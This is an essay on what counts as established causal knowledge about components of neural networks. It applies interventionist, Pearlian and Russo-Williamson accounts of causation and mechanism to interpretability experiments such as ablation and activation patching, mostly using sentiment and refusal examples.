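# What Counts as Established Causal Knowledge About Components of Neural Networks

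## Components, interventions and causal claims

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Engineers choose the layout of the calculation, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the steps the finished network follows to translate a sentence or refuse a dangerous request. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those steps. Researchers in the field make causal claims about parts of networks, such as that one block retrieves facts about Paris or that one pattern of activity makes a chatbot refuse. Developers who want to use these claims to edit, steer or monitor their systems need to know how strong the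 evidence is.

### The parts of a network

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the network is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they vary with the input. The network computes them in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's activations and produces new ones. A neuron, or unit, is one position in a layer's list of activations.

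Nearly all recent language models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. This running list is the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to it. An attention head is a small module that moves information between token positions, with a score for how much each position contributes to another. The other main module, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

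h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to ℓ

The term h_0 is the encoded input, and each later term is the contribution of one module. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Because the terms add, an experimenter can delete or replace one and let the rest of the computation run. The later terms then change too, since each module takes the running total as its input.

A residual stream of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern across all the numbers. The strength of a direction φ in the activations h is the projection φᵀh, a weighted sum. Researchers began studying directions because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers call a direction, or a small group of directions, a feature when they take it to represent one property of the input. A circuit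 is a set of parts and the connections between them that supposedly carry out one behaviour together. The word "component" covers all of these, from a single neuron to a whole circuit.

### Cause as what an intervention would change

In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner apply to neural networks the interventionist account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward defends. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, uses two small cases to explain why the word "intervention" needs care.

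A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both. Turning the needle by hand does not change the weather. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that somebody has set, P(storm | reading) differs from P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading)) = P(storm). In a different case, patients given a useless drug recover faster because they expect to. The intervention changes the outcome, even though the drug itself has no effect.

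Woodward therefore puts four conditions on an intervention on X with respect to Y. It must be the only thing that fixes the value of X. It must not reach Y by a route that misses X, as the placebo does. It must not itself result from something that affects Y by such a route. And it must leave Y's other causes as they were. He then defines the size of the effect as a difference,

Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B),

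where B stands for the background circumstances. In a non-linear system the difference depends on B, and neural networks are thoroughly non-linear, so a component has no single effect size that holds for all inputs.

Millière and Buckner add a stricter notion, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while every other variable in the system stays fixed. Holding the other variables fixed matters when a network has redundant components. If a researcher switches off one attention head and a later head compensates, the output barely changes, and the first head appears to have little effect. Holding the later head's output at its original value reveals the first head's effect.

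### Three strengths of claim

In a hypothetical example, a language model processes a film review followed by the words "Overall, the film was", and completes the sentence with "good" or "bad". A researcher finds a unit whose activation is high for favourable reviews and low for hostile ones, and proposes that it represents the review's sentiment. So far, the evidence shows only that the unit's activation correlates with sentiment, not that it affects the completion. Millière and Buckner compare such a finding to recovering a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Good instruments might make this possible, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

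The weakest causal claim about the unit is that it affects the behaviour. The researcher tests this *effect claim* by setting the unit to zero, an operation called ablation. If the model completes 95 of 100 reviews correctly before ablation and 70 after, the unit affects the completions. However, it might do so only because ablating it disrupts the model's processing in general.

The more specific *information claim* is that the unit affects the completion by carrying the sentiment of the review. The researcher can test this with activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. She copies the unit's value from a favourable review into the run on a hostile one, and the model now writes "good" in 60 of 100 attempts. When she instead copies the value from a different hostile review, the model writes "good" 55 times, so most of the effect comes from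 disturbing the unit and very little from sentiment. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) builds its tests around such comparisons, pairing each edit with another made at the same site by the same procedure but without the variable in question. Even a result of 60 against 5 would leave other explanations open. If the favourable reviews in the sample were also longer, the unit might carry length, and the researcher could settle the question only with reviews in which length and sentiment vary independently.

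Millière and Buckner take a further test for this claim from the philosophy of representation. On the mainstream view, an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, influences behaviour in a way that fits the task, and can get the property wrong. A sarcastic negative review is an obvious way to apply the test. If the unit's activation is high on the review, the model writes "good", and lowering the activation corrects the mistake, then the unit's errors coincide with the model's, as they should if the unit carries the model's estimate of sentiment.

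The still stronger *mechanism claim* is that the unit is part of the process by which the unmodified network produces its completions. An edit can succeed even when this claim is false. Suppose the model normally determines the completion through a separate group of neurons, and a later module activates only when the unit and that group carry conflicting signals. Their signals never conflict in ordinary text, so the module stays inactive. Patching the unit creates a conflict, which activates the module and flips the completion through a pathway that no real review has ever activated. *What Would Falsify It?* cites earlier work that found such dormant pathways behind apparently successful patching experiments. For the same reason, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, ties mechanistic claims to the computation of the unmodified model, because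 a manipulation may be causal without confirming the proposed interpretation of how the model normally works.

### Pearl's ladder

Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from a lower rung does not by itself answer a question on a higher one. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to interpretability, with a chatbot's refusals as the main example. In the table, h is the activations at some layer, y is whether the model refuses, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusals.

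| Rung | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? p(y given h) ≠ p(y) | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does setting the activations change how often the model refuses? p(y given do(h)) compared with p(y) | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
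| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, which change of activation would have produced a refusal? | The change would have caused refusal in this one run | Whether the same holds for other inputs |

Joshi and colleagues also discuss an example in which a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations, predicts positive or negative sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy. This result supports the claim that sentiment is decodable from layer 12, but it doesn't establish whether the model uses that information.

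The counterfactual rung is the contentious one. Pearl's procedure for it has three steps: infer the hidden factors that produced the observed run, set the variable to its new value, and recompute the outcome with the hidden factors unchanged. Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching carries out only the second step and lacks the structural model that the other two require. This seems too strict for statements about raw activations. The input, weights and random seed are all recorded, so little is left to infer, and rerunning the model on the same prompt with one number changed shows what would have happened. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching and true counterfactuals coincide. Their objection has more force for statements about concepts. "Had the model taken this review to be hostile, it would have written 'bad'" does not specify which activations would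 have been different, and many different edits could fit the description.

Moving to a higher rung does not remove that last difficulty. Joshi and colleagues discuss it as *identifiability*, meaning whether the evidence supports a single answer or fits a whole class of them. Suppose that patching a certain circuit restores a behaviour. The experiment is on the right rung for a causal claim, and it shows that the circuit is enough to shift the output, but a second circuit might do the same. Before calling the first circuit "the" mechanism, a researcher has to rule out such alternatives or state the equivalences up to which the answer is unique. The effect claim about the film-review unit therefore needs only an intervention, while the other two claims need interventions that distinguish the proposed account from its rivals.

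Published wording often goes further than this. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues scored 53.5% as worded more strongly than the method behind them allows, typically patching results described with verbs such as "encodes" or "performs". The figure is uncertain because language models did the scoring, their agreement was moderate, and the scheme treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". When the researchers stopped counting purely conventional phrases as overstatements, the share fell to 47%. They warn against treating the result as a sign that the underlying findings are unreliable, which is fair, since a sound experiment can be described loosely.

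### What is unusual about networks, and what stays hard

Researchers can control experiments on a neural network more tightly than is usually possible in medicine or neuroscience. With access to the network, they can read every activation exactly, set any of them to any value, and run the same input as many times as they like. The usual obstacle to causal inference is a confounder, a variable that correlates with both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, typically because it produces both. In the film-review case, the confounder is the review itself, since a favourable text raises the unit's activation and also makes "good" likely through any other routes that exist. Overwriting the activation removes its dependence on the review while leaving the text and the weights unchanged, so researchers do not have to match subjects or account for unrecorded differences between them.

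Woodward's conditions therefore hold almost by construction when X is a number inside the network. They are much harder to meet when X is "sentiment", because editing the number changes everything it encodes, and some of that may affect the output by a route unrelated to sentiment. This is the placebo problem again, and it partly explains Millière and Buckner's observation that networks can remain opaque to people who have full access to their architecture and weights.

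Part of the difficulty is choosing what to change. A unit may be only a fragment of a direction spread over hundreds of neurons, and it may also serve other concepts. Changing a direction raises a similar doubt. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusal need not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

The result can also depend on the replacement value. If the unit is never zero on real text, setting it to zero measures how the model behaves in a state that never occurred in training. An average over many reviews is less strange but can still be inconsistent with the other activations, and a value from another review also carries any other information about that review that the unit encodes. Joshi and colleagues warn that a measured effect may reflect where a patch came from, how the experimenter injected it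 and how strongly, as much as the variable under study.

The result of a patching or ablation study also depends on the choice of inputs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the reported result as an average over a chosen population of intervention tests. If patching the sentiment unit flips the completion for 90% of one-line reviews and none of the long ones, a study with equal numbers of each would report 45%, which is not the rate for either kind.

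Last, the researcher has to decide how to measure the change in output. A researcher who tracks only the relative probability of "good" and "bad" will record a success when "good" becomes more likely than "bad", even if the damaged model would now write a string of commas instead of either word.

### When a claim counts as established

The philosopher Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, calls a causal claim established when it meets the standards for use as evidence in assessing other claims. This requires high confidence that the claim is true and that it is stable, meaning that new evidence will not call it into question. A claim can pass a few good tests without meeting these standards. The standards do not require certainty, so an established claim can turn out to be false. Williamson's example is the claim that stress is the principal cause of stomach ulcers,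 which researchers can be said to have established before further investigation showed that the claim was false.

Williamson also distinguishes establishing a claim from acting on it as a precaution. A developer might reasonably turn on a simple alarm that monitors a suspected "deception" direction long before anyone has established what the direction does, because a false alarm does little harm. But citing the fact that the alarm has not gone off as evidence that a model is honest assumes that the direction tracks deception, and that claim has to be established first. Williamson argues that in medicine, establishing a causal claim normally requires evidence of a correlation and evidence of a mechanism that explains it.

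## Does a causal claim need dependence, a mechanism, or both?

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, first argued that establishing a causal claim requires evidence of both dependence and a mechanism. Philosophers call this the Russo-Williamson thesis and have disputed it ever since. If it holds for neural networks too, a researcher who shows that editing a component changes the output still needs evidence of a mechanism; if it doesn't, the editing experiment may be enough.

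### What the thesis requires

In *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences* (2023), Shan and Williamson set out Evidential Pluralism, a general version of the thesis that is not tied to medicine. They argue that to establish that A causes B, one normally has to establish both that A and B are "appropriately correlated" and that some "mechanism complex" involving A is responsible for B and can account for the extent of the correlation.

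By an appropriate correlation they mean that A still helps to predict B after one takes the potential confounders, C, into account:

P(B given A, C) ≠ P(B given C)

The potential confounders are the variables that current evidence gives some reason to suspect. Shan and Williamson leave out unforeseeable confounders, because a researcher who had to rule those out too could establish almost nothing without a very large randomised trial. The mechanism can be an organised set of parts whose activities produce B, or a continuous process that carries a signal from A to B. Only its existence matters, so a doctor can establish that a drug works without knowing exactly how.

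The word "complex" covers mechanisms that work against each other. The philosopher Julian Reiss imagines a case in which violent television makes some viewers more violent and deters others from violence, and the two effects cancel exactly. Social class, meanwhile, produces a correlation between watching and violence. There is both a correlation and a mechanism, yet watching does not cause violence. Shan and Williamson reply that a careful researcher would have controlled for social class, an obvious confounder, and would have weighed the two mechanisms together. For this reason, Wilde (2025), in *Evidential Pluralism and accounts of establishing*, considers the explicit mention of a complex an improvement on earlier wordings.

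The clause about extent also guards against inferring causation from a mechanism too weak to explain the whole correlation. Suppose heavy coffee drinkers have 40 more heart attacks per thousand people than everyone else, and the only known mechanism could produce 4. Something else must explain the other 36, and it may well explain the 4 as well.

The qualification "normally" allows two kinds of exception. The first occurs when a second cause would have produced B anyway, so A makes no difference to B and no correlation appears. Researchers can often still look for the correlation that would appear without the second cause, as when they hold the output of a backup attention head fixed before ablating the main one. The second is causation by absence. Failing to charge a phone can cause a missed call, but no physical process connects a charge that never happened to the missed call. This is mostly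 not a problem in neural networks, because an activation of zero is still a number and enters later sums like any other.

### Why both?

One argument for the thesis is that correlations have many explanations besides causation. Williamson's example is the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) review of mobile phones and cancer. In one large study, the heaviest phone users had more of certain cancers, and another large study, from Sweden, had similar results. Because the evidence for a mechanism was weak, the agency considered chance or bias the most likely explanation and neither accepted nor excluded a causal link. Better evidence of a mechanism would have made those explanations less likely. Evidence of a mechanism is also not enough on its own, because a long chain of processes may include some that cancel the effect.

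The other argument starts from how people use causal claims. Doctors use the claim that smoking causes lung cancer to predict that people who quit will get it less often, and the prediction can succeed only if smoking makes a difference to whether people get the disease. They also use the claim to explain why a particular patient fell ill. Russo and Williamson hold that such an explanation must identify a process that actually occurred, in this case the damage that smoke did to the patient's lungs. A claim that serves both purposes therefore implies both a dependence and a mechanism. The argument depends on this view of explanation. Someone who thinks it is enough to say that the patient would have stayed healthy without cigarettes does not need a mechanism to explain the illness.

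### What to establish and how to establish it

Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, objects that doctors have accepted treatments on the basis of clinical studies alone. His examples include aspirin for pain, general anaesthesia, and deep brain stimulation for advanced Parkinson's disease. Nobody yet knows how some of these treatments work.

The usual reply relies on the philosopher Phyllis Illari's distinction between the objects of evidence and its types. The objects are the propositions to establish, here that a correlation exists and that a mechanism exists. The types are the kinds of study that supply the evidence, such as trials, autopsies or laboratory experiments. The thesis requires both objects, and one type of study can sometimes supply evidence for both. According to Williamson, trials can do so when many good, independent ones agree on a large effect, nothing in established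 science makes a mechanism implausible, and researchers can exclude bias, confounding, selective searching and the various non-causal relations. One of the correlated variables must then cause the other, so some mechanism must link them. The order of events usually shows which is the cause. Williamson adds that these conditions rarely hold in practice, and that he can find hardly any examples in IARC's reviews.

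We can also infer a correlation from a mechanism. Some newborns cannot get enough oxygen because their lungs are immature, and doctors can pass their blood through a machine that oxygenates it outside the body. In early observational studies, survival rose from about 20% to about 80%. Doctors understood exactly what the machine did, so Williamson considers it established at that point that the treatment improved survival. Researchers nevertheless ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died.

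Requiring a mechanism can change the verdict on a causal claim, even if trials alone can show that a mechanism exists. A deliberately absurd trial shows how. In 2000, someone in the United States said a prayer for a randomly chosen half of a group of patients who had been in hospital in Israel between 1990 and 1996. That half turned out to have had shorter stays and shorter fevers. Anyone who looked only at the trial would have to take the result seriously. Williamson rejects it because established science rules out any process by which a prayer could cause a recovery years earlier.

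### Smoking, and weaker versions of the thesis

Smoking is the best-known historical case against the thesis. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians considered whether a common cause might produce both smoking and lung cancer, and concluded that cigarettes cause the disease. By 1976 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Richard Peto had 20 years of data on male British doctors, but nobody had yet confirmed how smoke produces tumours. The philosopher Alex Broadbent concludes that good evidence can justify a causal claim well before anyone identifies the mechanism.

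Defenders of the thesis can respond in two ways. They can say that the claim was not yet established, because an inherited tendency might have explained both smoking and cancer. This is hard to reconcile with the College's readiness to recommend public campaigns and restrictions on smoking. Or they can say that the epidemiology had already shown that some mechanism exists. Wilde also rejects this response, because such studies reveal very little about any mechanism. But the thesis never required details, and a large effect that survives every plausible confounder is good evidence that some process links smoke to tumours. However, if strong evidence of dependence is enough to show that a mechanism exists, requiring a mechanism adds little outside odd cases such as the prayer trial.

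Donald Gillies, another philosopher of medicine, prefers to weaken the demand by requiring an established correlation but only a plausible mechanism, meaning one that general background knowledge supports. In 1976, scientists knew that cigarette smoke contains many chemicals, that some of them probably reach the lungs, and that certain chemicals cause cancer. This knowledge was enough to make a mechanism plausible without any experiment designed to confirm one.

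Wilde sees a dilemma here, because the strict thesis conflicts with the history of smoking and the weaker version conflicts with the argument from explanation. If "smoking causes cancer" implies that a mechanism exists, then anyone who establishes the causal claim has also established that a mechanism exists, not just that one is plausible. He suggests that a plausible mechanism is enough to establish the causal claim, and that establishing the claim then establishes that the mechanism exists.

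This seems to produce evidence from nowhere. Wilde's answer draws on the knowledge theory of establishing, which Wilde also defends against Shan and Williamson. On this theory, a claim is established for a person when it follows from what she knows. If the doctors of 1976 knew that smoking causes cancer, it followed that a mechanism existed. The proposal is consistent, but it gives researchers no extra way to check the mechanism. In practice, they would have to collect the same evidence that Gillies asks for.

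A more radical position holds that either kind of evidence can be enough to establish a causal claim, and that a mechanism is needed for understanding and explanation but not for prediction. Illari takes an intermediate position. She argues that the original thesis was ambiguous about how much evidence of a mechanism is needed and which mechanism the evidence must concern, and that some weaker readings are true while stronger ones are false. The second of these questions is the most important one for neural networks.

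### Rival explanations inside a network

The debate so far concerns patients and populations. In a network, researchers can exclude some of the rival explanations at once by setting an activation directly. The table covers the explanations Williamson lists for a correlation between A and B. Unless otherwise noted, A is a component's activation and B is the network's output.

| Rival explanation | Does setting the activation exclude it? | Example in a network |
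|---|---|---|
| B causes A | Yes | A chatbot's earlier words affect its later activations, but an edited activation gets its value from the researcher |
| A confounder produces both | Yes for the activation, no for the property it supposedly carries | An activation copied from favourable reviews may also carry their length |
| The groups received different treatment | Only if all other settings match | The edited runs use less precise arithmetic than the unedited ones |
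| Somebody measured the outcome differently | No | A grader knows which answers came from the edited model |
| Chance | No | Ten prompts happen to suit the hypothesis |
| Fishing among many comparisons | No | A researcher tests 1,000 components and reports the best one |
| Separate trends over time | Yes, once training has ended | A component and a skill both develop during training, and neither produces the other |
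| Overlapping meanings or definitions | No | "The refusal component" means whichever part changes refusals, so of course it changes refusals |
| Part and whole | No | A neuron's activation is part of its layer's activations |
| Mathematical or physical laws | No | Next-word probabilities sum to one, so raising "good" must lower something else |

Confounding and reverse causation cause much of the trouble in establishing causal claims in medicine, and an exact edit to a network deals with both. Because a network's runs are repeatable, a single comparison is enough to establish what one edit does on one prompt. Shan and Williamson would call this a single-case claim, as opposed to a generic claim about what usually happens. Interpretability researchers mostly want generic claims, which can still be wrong by chance because the prompts tested are only a sample.

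Suppose an edit to a component helps the model on half of all prompts and harms it on the other half. On ten random prompts, it will help on eight or more about 5.5% of the time. A researcher who tests 1,000 components with edits like this should expect about 55 to look useful. If she retests those 55 on ten new prompts, about three will pass again. Perfect control over the activations would not prevent this, because the error comes from her choice of prompts and components.

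Part-whole relations can also be mistaken for causal ones. If a researcher changes one attention head's output, the residual stream changes too, because the stream is a sum that includes that output. This doesn't yet show what the network does with the change. Similarly, damaging a neuron changes the activity of a circuit that contains it simply because the neuron's activity is part of the circuit's. To support a causal claim, the researcher has to measure an outcome separate from the component, such as the next word the model writes.

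### The existence of a mechanism comes almost free

In medicine, it can be hard to tell whether any mechanism exists, as the phone case shows. In a network, the researcher can usually tell before starting, because engineers wrote down the computation graph, the complete list of which operations feed into which others. The modules of a transformer all share the residual stream, so a change in one can reach the output directly or through any selection of later modules. With n later modules, there are 2ⁿ routes. In a model with 12 layers and two modules per layer, the first module has 23 later ones and so 8,388,608 routes to the output, not counting separate heads and token positions.

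This creates a problem for the thesis. If setting a component's activation changes the output and nothing else differs between the runs, the change must have travelled along one or more of the routes from the component to the output. Good evidence of dependence is then always evidence that some mechanism exists. The same was arguably true of smoking, but getting such evidence took decades of data and the exclusion of many confounders, whereas in a network it takes one edit and a look at the network's diagram.

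Asking for a mechanism can expose some errors, because some routes of influence don't exist. In models that generate text from left to right, each token position can draw on earlier positions but never on later ones. If an edit at the tenth token appears to change an activation at the fifth during the same pass through the network, the researcher should look for a bug in her code, for the same reason that Williamson dismisses the prayer trial. But most experiments that mislead interpretability researchers don't have this kind of fault, so the check doesn't catch them.

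A route is not a mechanism. Williamson warns against equating a mechanism with a causal graph, because the organisation of the parts matters too. A chimney, for instance, draws smoke out purely because of how its bricks are arranged in space. But requiring some mechanism still rules out little. The whole network is an organised set of parts that together produce the output, so it counts as a mechanism on Williamson's broad definition and meets the requirement.

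Gillies's weaker version rules out even less when applied to networks. His test of plausibility works in medicine because chemistry and physiology already make some processes more likely than others. Researchers have much less general knowledge of what happens inside trained networks, and an imaginative researcher can think of a plausible story for almost any component. For networks, then, the requirement has to be for a particular mechanism, which means giving up Shan and Williamson's rule that the existence of some mechanism is enough.

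### Accounting for the extent of the effect

The clause that Shan and Williamson added about extent helps with this. Suppose, with new hypothetical numbers for the earlier film-review unit, that in ordinary runs the model writes "good" after 90% of the reviews that activate the unit strongly and 20% of those that activate it weakly. When the researcher sets the unit high and low on the same reviews, the gap shrinks from 70 percentage points to 10. The unit's routes to the output therefore account for only about a seventh of the correlation. Most of the rest comes from the review itself, which affects the completion through other parts of the network.

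The thesis is too strict here, however. In medicine, a mechanism that explains so little of a correlation casts doubt on the whole causal claim, as in the coffee example. In the network, the researcher measured the 10-point effect directly while keeping the reviews the same. If the result holds up on fresh reviews, she has established that the unit has a small effect, but she can no longer claim that it determines the model's output.

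The clause is more useful once somebody proposes a specific route. Suppose an edit changes 30 answers in 100, and the researcher believes it works through one head in a later layer. She repeats the edit while holding that head at its original value, and 25 answers still change. Unless another part of the network compensates for the frozen head, her proposed route accounts for only about 5 of the 30 changes, and she needs a better hypothesis. However, the clause doesn't require anyone to propose a specific route, since the network as a whole always accounts for all 30 changes.

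### Carrying a claim to new cases

Extrapolating from the cases that researchers have studied to others gives a stronger reason to look for a particular mechanism. Williamson argues that extrapolating from one population to another is sound when their mechanisms are similar enough. IARC classed benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke, as a cause of human cancer without any human study that measured both exposure and cancer. The agency had excellent animal studies and strong evidence that the mechanism was similar in humans. D-limonene, a compound in citrus peel, caused cancer in male rats, but the mechanism depended on a protein specific to them, so the agency did not extend the finding to people.

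Extending a causal claim to a new population also requires that no other mechanism there cancels the effect. In the early twentieth century, Nikolai Anitschkow showed that cholesterol in the diet damages the arteries of rabbits, and that the same process occurs in humans. Rats did not show the effect, which suggested that some animals have a second mechanism that cancels it. Humans might have had one too, so Williamson thinks it was right to leave open whether dietary cholesterol damages human arteries.

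Similarly, a refusal direction that works on English prompts may fail on French ones, or a later round of training may give the model a component that counteracts it. The researcher needs to know whether the network uses the same routes in both cases. Showing that a route exists isn't enough, because there are millions for either set of prompts and in either version of the model. Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, recommends comparing two mechanisms at the stages where they are most likely to differ. For the refusal direction, the researcher might check whether the same later heads respond to it in both languages.

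Williamson allows that we can sometimes infer similarity without knowing the details. Biologists sometimes infer it from shared ancestry, and two chatbots trained from the same original model are a roughly similar case. A shared original model is weaker evidence of similarity than a direct comparison, because later training can change the parts that matter.

Unlike a medical researcher, a network researcher can often avoid extrapolation. If she wonders whether an English result holds in French, she can run the French prompts. For claims about cases she can test this way, dependence under good controls is enough, so the either-or view is closer to the truth than the original thesis. Mechanisms matter most for cases that nobody can test in advance, such as a jailbreak that nobody has written yet or a model that developers have yet to train. These cases also worry developers most. To extend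 a claim to them, a researcher has to argue that the network will go on using the same mechanism. What counts as the same depends on how finely she divides the computation, since hardly any two prompts share a mechanism at the level of individual multiplications, while all prompts share one at the level of the whole network.

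## What counts as a mechanism in a trained network

To argue that a network will use the same mechanism on new inputs, a researcher has to say which parts belong to the mechanism, what each part does and how they work together. Pointing to a route from the component to the output is not enough, because every edit that affects the output does so through some route. Philosophers have long debated how to describe mechanisms in cells and brains, and interpretability researchers have borrowed several of their answers.

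### Three accounts of mechanism

Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* describes a group of philosophers, the New Mechanists, who hold that a mechanism's parts can be spread out and hard to delimit, can lack any intended purpose, and can behave differently in isolation than in the whole system. They dropped most of an older picture of mechanisms as machines like pocket watches, with clearly bounded parts that a designer had given particular jobs. Their view suits trained networks, where engineers choose the layers but nobody assigns jobs to the neurons.

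In an influential definition by the New Mechanists Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon, with conditions that start and end the process. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026), where XAI means "explainable AI", applies this definition to a network that classifies images. The process starts with the trained weights and an image. Filters, which are small grids of weights, slide over the image and respond to patterns such as edges. Other operations set negative values to zero and merge neighbouring values. The process ends when the network produces a probability for each class. The neurons and filters are the entities, and the operations are the activities.

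William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen put more weight on function. To explain a mechanism, they say, scientists must find its parts, work out what each contributes and show how the parts' organisation produces the phenomenon. Researchers split the behaviour into simpler functions (decomposition) and assign each function to a part (localisation). They can then recompose the parts into a model and check whether it behaves like the original system. On this account, scientists may infer that a part exists before they can observe it, which helps when the part is a direction spread over hundreds of neurons. But they still need evidence that something in the system performs the function, not just a sensible way of dividing up the task.

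In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) take a less demanding definition from the literature on causality, in which a mechanism is a causal chain from a cause to an effect. They recommend it to interpretability researchers because it is precise, but they also propose the harder goal of recovering the network's algorithm, by which they mean a complete causal graph that explains how the model will behave on new inputs.

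Williamson would not accept even a complete graph as a mechanism, because arrows between variables leave out how the parts are arranged, such as the bricks of his chimney. Physical arrangement hardly matters in software, but arrows alone also leave out how inputs combine. Suppose arrows run from the features "not" and "good" to a model's rating of a film. The same arrows fit a model that adds the two signals and a model in which "not" reverses the effect of "good", but only the second can handle "not good" properly. The equations behind the arrows distinguish the two models. Since a network's equations are available, a graph that includes them and the order of the steps largely answers Williamson's objection.

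### Testing whether a part belongs

In 2007, Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. Scientists should be able to change the behaviour of the whole by changing the part, and change the part by changing the behaviour of the whole. If they can do neither, the part is irrelevant. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) discusses one of his examples. Blood flow in the brain increases when people perform a mental task, but preventing the increase would not stop them. Craver concludes that the increase is not part of the mechanism, even though it reliably accompanies the task.

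Researchers can apply both halves of the test to a network. To study a chatbot's refusals, they can ablate an attention head and see whether the refusals change. They can also replace harmless requests with harmful ones and see whether the head's activation changes. A head whose activation changes but whose ablation doesn't affect refusals is like the blood flow. A head that passes only the first half of the test may be like a beating heart, which people need for any mental task but which Craver does not count as part of the mechanism for a particular one.

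Baumgartner and several co-authors objected that the second half of the test is impossible as Craver stated it. Craver required interventions that meet Woodward's conditions, so an intervention on the whole must affect the part only through the whole. But the behaviour of the whole depends on what its parts do, so an intervention that changes the behaviour must change some of the parts at the same time. It therefore affects those parts directly, which Woodward's conditions forbid.

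Piccinini, in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, replies that scientists do such experiments all the time. Someone who pushes a full shopping cart also pushes the groceries, and it would be odd to say there are two causal paths, one to the cart and one to the groceries. The philosopher Beate Krickel answers in the comments that Woodward's theory defines causal paths between variables, so different variables mean different paths. She thinks the objection requires only that one intervention change both variables at once.

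This dispute makes little difference to experiments on networks. A researcher changes the request, and the activations and the refusal change as a result; she doesn't intervene on "refusing" itself. Piccinini similarly describes top-down experiments as interventions on the input to the whole.

Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich rebuilt the test along these lines in 2021. They treat the phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output, and count a part as belonging to the mechanism if it lies causally between the two. They call the new test *matched interlevel experiments*. Applied to an attention head and refusals, it has four conditions:

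- **Inhibition:** when the request is harmful, suppressing the head prevents or alters the refusal.
- **Stimulation:** activating the head produces a refusal.
- **Detection:** when the request is harmful and nobody interferes, the head is active and the model refuses.
- **Matching:** the activity that the researcher suppresses or produces is of the same kind as the activity she detects, and the ranges overlap.

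The matching condition is particularly useful for networks because researchers can set an activation to any value. Suppose the head's output has a strength between 8 and 12 on real harmful requests, but refusals appear only when the researcher raises it to 60. The stimulation result fails the matching condition, so she hasn't shown that the head produces refusals in ordinary use.

### What the new test misses

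Baumgartner and Casini point out that the new test can show that a part belongs to a mechanism but can't rule one out. Craver and his co-authors accept that some genuine parts fail it. Either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma, so removing one has no effect. A backup attention head can hide the effect of an ablation in the same way. A researcher therefore can't use a failed test to show that her list contains only genuine parts.

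Another example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the axle between the pedals in place. Craver and his co-authors count the bracket as part of the mechanism, although pedalling doesn't change it and stimulating it can't make the bicycle move. Baumgartner and Casini reply that gravity and moderate temperatures would then count too, because cycling depends on them just as much.

Weights are the closest thing in a network to a bracket, because they affect every output but no input changes them. A researcher who counts all such parts as part of the mechanism may have to include nearly every weight in the network. If she excludes them all, she is left with activations and no account of how one produces the next. The practical solution is to count only the weights that connect the relevant activations, but the test doesn't justify that limit.

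Baumgartner and Casini also construct a case in which a part passes all the tests but never carries any influence from the input to the output. In a network version of the case, the part is a head, and there are three kinds of prompt. In English prompts, the head is always active, and the model refuses when both the head and a second component are active. In French prompts, the request has no effect on the head, but activating the head produces a refusal. In prompts containing code, harmful requests activate the head, but refusals depend only on the second component. A researcher who runs the inhibition test in English, the stimulation test in French and the detection test on code will get three positive results. Yet a harmful request never causes a refusal through the head in any of the three kinds of prompt.

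To avoid this mistake, researchers need to run the tests on the same kind of prompt and check the whole route at once. Baumgartner and Casini recommend holding the other route fixed and then changing the input. If the researcher freezes the second component at its value on a harmless request and then makes the request harmful, any change in the refusal must have come through some other route. Here, the refusal does not change for any of the three kinds of prompt.

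Their No De-Coupling theory turns the impossibility objection into a definition. Under this theory, something is a constituent if it belongs to a minimal set of the phenomenon's parts such that nothing can change the phenomenon without changing at least one member of the set. For a network, this suggests testing a proposed list of the parts responsible for refusals by looking for an edit or a change of prompt that alters refusals but leaves every listed part unchanged. Finding one shows that the list is incomplete, while a long search that finds none supports the list but cannot prove it complete.

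### What interpretability researchers mean by a mechanism

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic" in interpretability. It can refer to research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, to any research on a network's internals, to the work of one community, or to the whole field. Calling a paper "mechanistic" therefore doesn't show that it identifies a mechanism.

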